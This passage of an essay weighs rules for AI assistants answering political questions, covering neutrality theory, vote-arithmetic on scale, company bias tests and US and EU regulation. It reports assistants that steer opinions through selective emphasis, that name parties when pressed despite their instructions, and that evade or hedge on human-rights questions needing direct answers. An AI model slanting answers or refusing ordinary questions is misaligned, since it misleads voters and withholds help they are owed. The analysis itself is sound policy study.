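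It also needs a baseline. Without an assistant, the 18-year-old might have searched the web, and in Luettgau and colleagues' experiment, searching changed people's opinions roughly as much as using a chatbot did. So an assistant can have a large effect compared with getting no answer but none compared with a search engine. Effects are still worth measuring, because an unexpected shift toward one party is a good reason to check the answers for omissions, even though the shift alone doesn't show that they were unfair.

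### How much neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that neither people nor AI can be completely neutral. (Jillian Fisher also led the experiment with liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5.) They say every response to a political question takes some kind of position, since even a commitment to neutrality puts tolerance and civility above other values. The middle of the political spectrum isn't neutral either, because moderates have views too, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody could confirm an assistant was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.

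Neutrality faces technical obstacles. People with political views write the training text and rate the answers, and a model that is balanced on average can still give one user a slanted answer.

Much of this argument applies to neutrality of effect, already the least attractive kind. For example, the point about silence concerns who gains from staying silent. The point about moderates counts against an assistant that always recommends a compromise, but not against one that describes what the left, right and centre want. Hidden intentions are a smaller problem with a company than with a politician, because an auditor can read the company's training instructions and system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). The hardest point to answer is that somebody has to decide which views belong in a balanced account, and no procedure can decide that without a political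 judgement.

Fisher and colleagues also discuss a reply from political philosophy that a principle can be neutral in its justification if it can be justified without assuming that one idea of the good life is better than another. A socialist and a libertarian could both accept a rule that assistants describe each party's plans with equal care, since each wants a fair hearing. The rule still depends on tolerance, so it won't satisfy someone who wants the other side silenced, but it departs from neutrality much less than favouring a party does.

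The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that neutrality can also be a matter of degree. Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, an assistant can refuse, offer related facts without answering, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. Across conversations, it can treat all users alike or mirror each user's politics, and its maker can publish the assistant's leanings. The eighth approach is a market of many assistants with different leanings.

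Each neutrality rule has a drawback. Refusing to answer political questions may keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and labeling an answer as biased leaves the bias in place. Giving only facts can also mislead. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the assistant gives only the current share, they may take that figure as a recommendation.

Mirroring makes little sense for an unattached person, because she has no settled politics to mirror and the assistant would have to guess.

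### The argument from scale

Parents' influence on a generation partly cancels out, but one assistant may lean the same way in millions of conversations.

Suppose 1,000,000 people are about to vote for the first time, 20% of them ask an assistant about the election, and a net 2% of those who ask switch to party A. Then 200,000 people ask, and party A gains 4,000 votes. If those 4,000 people would otherwise have voted for party B, the gap between the two parties changes by 8,000 votes.

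Parents could produce the same result in a different way. Suppose 510,000 of the new voters have parents who favour party A, 490,000 have parents who favour party B, and parents determine the votes of 20% of the children in each group. Then 102,000 children follow their parents to party A and 98,000 to party B, a difference of 4,000. The parents influenced 200,000 people, but nearly all of that influence cancelled out.

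The two results are equal in size but have different origins. The parents' small surplus for party A reflects what a generation of citizens thinks. The assistant's lean may come from its training text or from one company's decision, and a software update could reverse it overnight for all its users.

Competition changes the sum. If several assistants share the market, then:

net votes for party A = N × a × (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …)

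N is the number of new voters, and a is the share of them who ask an assistant. For each assistant, s is the share of those people who use it, and d is the net share of its users who switch to party A. d is negative if more switch to party B.

| Assistants in the market | Calculation | Net votes for party A |
|---|---|---|
| One, leaning to A | 200,000 × 2% | 4,000 |
| Two with 80% and 20% of users, leaning to A and B | 3,200 − 800 | 2,400 |
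| Three with 50%, 30% and 20%, leaning to A, to B and neither way | 2,000 − 1,200 + 0 | 800 |
| Two with 50% each, leaning to A and B | 2,000 − 2,000 | 0 |
| Two with 50% each, both leaning to A | 2,000 + 2,000 | 4,000 |

A market of assistants with different political leanings could therefore protect an election result. But Fisher and colleagues concede that no such market exists yet, since most models they know of lean liberal, and the last row shows that competition doesn't help when all the assistants lean the same way.

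Differing leans also protect the vote total more than they protect individual voters. When two assistants lean equally in opposite directions, the net change is zero, but 4,000 people have still switched because of the assistant they happened to use. Someone with firm views might choose an assistant that shares them, but an 18-year-old is more likely to use whichever one came with her phone or school account.

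The example's numbers are on the high side. Campaigns and Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* describes a Rainey Center poll in which about one in five voters had used AI for politics or might, but Pew found only 8% of adults using chatbots for the midterms. A net switch of 2% is about what Lin and colleagues achieved by telling a chatbot to campaign for Kamala Harris, which ordinary assistants don't do. With 8% asking and 0.5% switching, party A would gain 400 votes. Years of repeated use could raise the figure, but nobody has measured that. For now, the argument from scale supports monitoring assistants closely more than it supports keeping them out of politics.

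### Five rules compared

Each of the five rules below guards against a different kind of influence, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

| Rule | Influence it presupposes | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse voting advice | A recommendation changes votes | Ask for advice in many ways, keep pushing, and count the recommendations |
| Give balanced accounts | Omissions, order and wording change opinions | Ask mirror-image questions, and have people from each side look for missing arguments |
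| Offer no unsolicited opinion | Users defer to what the assistant seems to think | Count political opinions in answers to users who didn't ask for one |
| Match parties to the user's stated priorities | Advice does harm when something other than the user's wishes shapes it | Compare the advice with a published formula, and check that a change of name or accent makes no difference |
| Disclose sources and method | A hidden slant does more harm than a visible one | Check that the links support the answer and that outsiders can repeat the company's tests |

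Refusing to give voting advice is the easiest rule to check, but the least informed voters lose the most from it. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving such advice in March 2026. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, objects that the ban ignores how well chatbots can adapt to what a voter knows and cares about. Unlike a voter with a well-informed friend, someone like Luis, whose family never discussed politics, may have nobody else to ask. In the German test, the least interested and least educated voters stood to gain the most from Gemini's advice.

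A partly enforced refusal is worse in one respect, because it favors experienced users, who will press for an answer, over newcomers, who may take the first refusal as final. In 2024 OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users explicitly asked, but Atkinson and Saproza report that the models they tried usually named a party when pressed.

An assistant is right to refuse when the user has given it no basis for an answer, like the users in Zilinsky's audit who said only that they felt politically homeless. It can still explain what the parties disagree about, or ask which problems the person wants a government to solve.

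Balance is the rule with the most evidence behind it. The slanted versions of GPT-3.5 changed people's minds by raising some considerations and leaving out others, and chatbots are most persuasive when they give many facts. An assistant that gives one side's facts and omits the other's can therefore be very persuasive, whatever its tone.

But balance can make answers hard to use. Covering seven German parties on three issues means describing 21 positions, and a new citizen who asked one short question may stop reading before the fourth party. A short overview with an offer of more detail would suit her better, though someone then has to choose what to include.

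Assistants can also present several viewpoints on questions that don't need balance. In early 2025, Fisher and colleagues put questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to several models. They thought these questions deserved direct answers. GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 69% of its answers and avoided the question in another 17%. Both models are now old, and the answers were classified by GPT-4o, which human checkers agreed with on about 75% of a small sample. Still, an answer that treats the right to vote as one opinion among several could mislead a newcomer from a country without free elections.

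A ban on unsolicited opinions takes almost nothing away from users, since anyone who wants an opinion can ask. The ban probably achieves little by itself, because Hess and McAvoy found no sign that students adopted the views their teachers disclosed, and a chatbot can change minds without stating a view. It may be most useful for preventing an assistant from gaining the kind of authority on values that it can reasonably have on facts.

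Matching parties to a user's priorities is the rule that most directly serves her wishes, if she has any. An assistant has one advantage over a questionnaire here, because the user can name the issues she cares about instead of answering the designers' questions. But Atkinson and Saproza also note that models in earlier research struggled to place German parties where the parties placed themselves in Wahl-O-Mat, and that a model that doesn't search the web will miss promises made after its training ended.

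An assistant could give someone who mentions only one worry a precise-looking party match based on guesses. A good matching rule would require the assistant to explain the parties' remedies before naming a party, and to admit when the person's answers don't favour any of them.

Disclosing an assistant's political slant helps auditors more than it helps new voters. People who noticed that their version of GPT-3.5 was slanted changed their views about as much as those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues nonetheless propose a "political nutrition label" that would break down a model's leanings on economic and social questions, with separate labels for different countries and languages. Someone who doesn't yet know what "economically left" means would learn little from the label, but a journalist or a rival company could use it to embarrass a firm whose assistant was slanted.

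Links to sources are more useful to her, at least when they lead to a page in her language. A full account of the assistant's method may not be possible. The makers of Wahl-O-Mat can publish the formula that ranks the parties, so critics can dispute its assumptions, but nobody can explain with the same certainty why a language model recommended the AfD to a particular voter. Atkinson and Saproza worry that a company could nudge people toward the "right" parties while appearing neutral.

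On this evidence, assistants should give balanced accounts and withhold their opinions by default. They should match a user with parties or candidates when she asks for this and has said what she cares about. Companies should publish enough for outsiders to test both the accounts and the matching. A general ban on voting advice would protect people from some bad recommendations, but it would not address slanted explanations, and it would take away the help that disengaged voters have the most to gain from.

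### What companies promise and measure

The largest companies already promise something close to this. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, says an assistant must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI counts selective emphasis, omitted viewpoints and refusals to discuss controversial topics as ways of steering. The assistant should generally give context without taking a stance on moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, but it should say plainly that slavery is wrong.

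OpenAI's rules cover what its assistants should aim for and how they should answer, but OpenAI doesn't promise that the answers will leave opinions unchanged. One rule favors views that are already widely accepted, because it says assistants should give each view attention in proportion to both its acceptance and the evidence for it. Considering evidence protects against false balance, but considering acceptance means that a new party with 2% support gets a sentence where an old one gets a paragraph, even if the evidence for their policies is equally good.

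In one of OpenAI's model answers, a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action. The assistant summarizes both sides and then asks for the user's own view. This question may help an unattached user think, but, like the Connecticut letter, it also prompts her to take a position, which she may then start defending. An assistant would do better to ask whether she wants to know more.

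OpenAI also lets outside developers override the neutral default in products they build on its models. It gives the example of an assistant that a developer has told to oppose affirmative action, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A new citizen could meet such an assistant on the website of an organization that helps immigrants. In ChatGPT, OpenAI rules out outside customization that would undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. In March 2026, it also described a commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. In products other than ChatGPT, developers should have to tell users when they have changed the political default.

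People who agree that assistants should be objective may still disagree about how to apply that principle. When OpenAI consulted members of the public about its rules, they largely agreed with the one on objectivity, but disagreements were concentrated in subjects that included political content.

Anthropic trains its assistant, Claude, to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) attributes this principle to Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic rewards answers that reflect those values during training and repeats its neutrality instructions in Claude's system prompt. Before releasing a model, it tests the model on prompts that express views from across the political spectrum. A model would score poorly if it defended one position at length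 and gave the opposing one a single sentence. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 96%.

OpenAI's test looks for a wider range of faults. As OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains, it covers 100 topics with five questions each, from emotionally liberal through neutral to emotionally conservative. Another model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
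- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing a political question without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The worst of the older models, o3, scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. The most common faults were personal opinions, uneven coverage and amplification.

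OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If about 3% are political, as in the WildChat collection, then less than about 0.3% of political responses show signs of bias. That is still low, though the estimate depends on a grader that OpenAI built from its own model. The test also leaves out web search, where the choice of sources can introduce a slant.

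Neither company's test fits an unattached user very well. Prompts that express a view show how an assistant treats people who already have one. OpenAI's neutral questions fit better, but they make up only a fifth of its set. Someone who asks what the parties stand for may follow up with questions that depend on the first answer, so a small slant at the start could shape the whole conversation. A better test would simulate this kind of user over ten or twenty messages and record which parties' arguments she had seen.

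*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of how well 16 models follow their makers' rules, used language models to write the test cases and grade the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Claude's constitution and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation, though OpenAI's models were relatively good at presenting varied political opinions. Companies have since replaced both models, but the mixed result is a reason not to rely on a single score for neutrality.

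Advertising could give companies a reason to abandon these rules. Erikson worries that chatbots could one day insert sponsored political messages and tailor a campaign's message to narrow groups of voters. OpenAI prohibits using its tools for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate. It also banned political advertisements from its platform for the 2026 elections, but that ban is a company policy that OpenAI can change.

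### Government rules and political pressure

Governments have taken different approaches. The Dutch data protection authority told voters not to use chatbots for voting advice in the parliamentary election of October 2025. Erikson reports that popular chatbots had recommended two of the 15 parties far too often, leaving voters with a picture of politics with no middle ground. A warning respects adults' choices because they are free to ignore it, but people who don't follow the news are the least likely to hear it.

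American federal neutrality rules began in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two principles for the language models agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, under which developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The neutrality principle mainly restricts what developers intend.

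Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, turned these principles into contract terms in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo requires agencies to obtain basic documents about a model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, tests that compare answers to paired political questions, and features that make a model cite its sources. An agency can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had included the principles in its purchasing guidance. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

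These terms would cover a model that a federal agency bought to answer new citizens' questions, but not what an assistant tells an 18-year-old at home. The case for official rules is strongest for the agency's model, because through it the government would be speaking to people about how to choose their leaders.

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, published a draft policy that reaches much further. It covers AI companies that distort answers to serve ideological objectives they don't disclose. The FTC argues that these companies may be deceiving customers who reasonably expect accuracy and objectivity. The law firm BCLP notes that a clear disclaimer could change what customers reasonably expect, so a company could apparently comply by announcing its assistant's lean. BCLP also calls a policy statement the least binding tool the agency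 has.

The principle is reasonable, since someone new to politics who expects a neutral assistant and gets one that promotes a side has been misled. The difficulty is who decides what counts as ideological. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the FTC's examples include companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against groups of people. Users would disagree about whether that training is ideological or corrects an existing bias.

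Critics fear that officials will use such rules to control answers they dislike. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the judge of what is true. Free Press's *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* calls the proposal an unconstitutional attempt to police speech. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complains that the FTC identifies no deceived consumers and ignores Supreme Court decisions that protect speech in new media, including video games.

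Political pressure can lead companies to change their chatbots' answers even if a rule never survives in court. An opinion article in The New Republic compares complaints about biased chatbots to "working the refs", a tactic that Rich Bond, then the Republican Party chairman, described in 1992, in which coaches complain about calls in the hope of friendlier ones later. The article's best example is from July 2025, when Missouri's attorney general sent formal demands to four technology companies because their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. A company might change its chatbot's answers to avoid an investigation without its users ever knowing.

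The article is openly partisan, but it concedes that most chatbots lean left on the measures available, so the pressure can be a response to a real fault. The danger is not limited to one party. A Democratic administration could use a rule against misinformation in the same way, and the FTC itself accuses Colorado of forcing companies to change their models' answers to suit the state's ideology.

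Official pressure is also worse than one company's bias under the argument from scale, because a government that can threaten every company may push all their assistants the same way. Without that pressure, competing companies may lean in different directions and partly cancel out.

A safer arrangement would have governments require tests but not grade the answers. Companies would publish their rules, their test questions and a sample of answers, and independent auditors would check whether the assistants followed the rules. Erikson recommends something similar and points to the European Union, which already requires audits under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Auditors have political views too, and the choice of test questions can favour a side. But if the questions and answers are public, a critic can rerun the test with different questions, whereas a regulator's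 private judgement is harder to check.

### Whether unattached users need stricter rules

The case for special protection is that a slanted answer may have more influence on people who have little else to compare it with. They are also less likely to notice a missing argument. If an assistant were their main source on politics for years, its early answers might shape which later ones they believed.

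The evidence that politically unattached people are more vulnerable to persuasion is thinner than the theory suggests. The persuasion experiments included few unattached people, and participants who knew nothing about a subject changed their views about as much as the others. Sevi's chatbot taught unaffiliated young Americans a good deal but had little effect on which party they preferred. These results are a weak basis for giving unattached people a restricted service, though they don't rule out greater vulnerability.

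Paternalism is a more serious objection for some users than others. The 45-year-old new citizen has the same vote as her neighbours and has passed a test on how the government works. If the assistant will tell her neighbour which party fits his views but won't do the same for her, it treats her as a lesser citizen. She might reasonably see it as one more institution doubting that she belongs.

Assistants also have no reliable way to identify unattached people. An assistant could guess from a user's age, language or questions, but it could misclassify the many immigrants who have firm views and the many lifelong residents who have none. If 10% of 1,000,000 users were unattached, and a program correctly flagged 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else, it would flag 80,000 unattached people and 90,000 others. More than half of the people it restricted would not need the protection,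 and it would miss 20,000 unattached people.

Asking users directly about their party loyalty would be more accurate, but the question may strengthen whatever leaning they already have. Their answers would also give the company a record of its users' politics, which is valuable to campaigns and dangerous to anyone who fled a government that kept such records.

Stricter rules would most harm people whom parties already neglect. If an assistant becomes evasive whenever a user seems new to politics, an immigrant whom no party has contacted will get little help from the assistant either. Erikson makes the related point that people need some political knowledge to use conventional guides well.

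It would be better to give everyone the rules that suit an unattached user. By default, an assistant would assume no party loyalty, define political terms, include each serious position and make no recommendation until the user has said what she wants. People with settled views would lose little, since they can ask for the best case for their own side. The assistant would respond to the question, such as a request for advice that states no priorities, and would not need to classify the user.

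Children are the exception, for the same reason as in schools. A user's age is not always easy to establish, but it is easier to establish than their lack of a party, and OpenAI's rules already allow a model's behaviour to vary with age. An assistant could reasonably explain to a young child what elections are for without advising whom to support. A 16-year-old who can vote this year should get the same answer as the new citizen.
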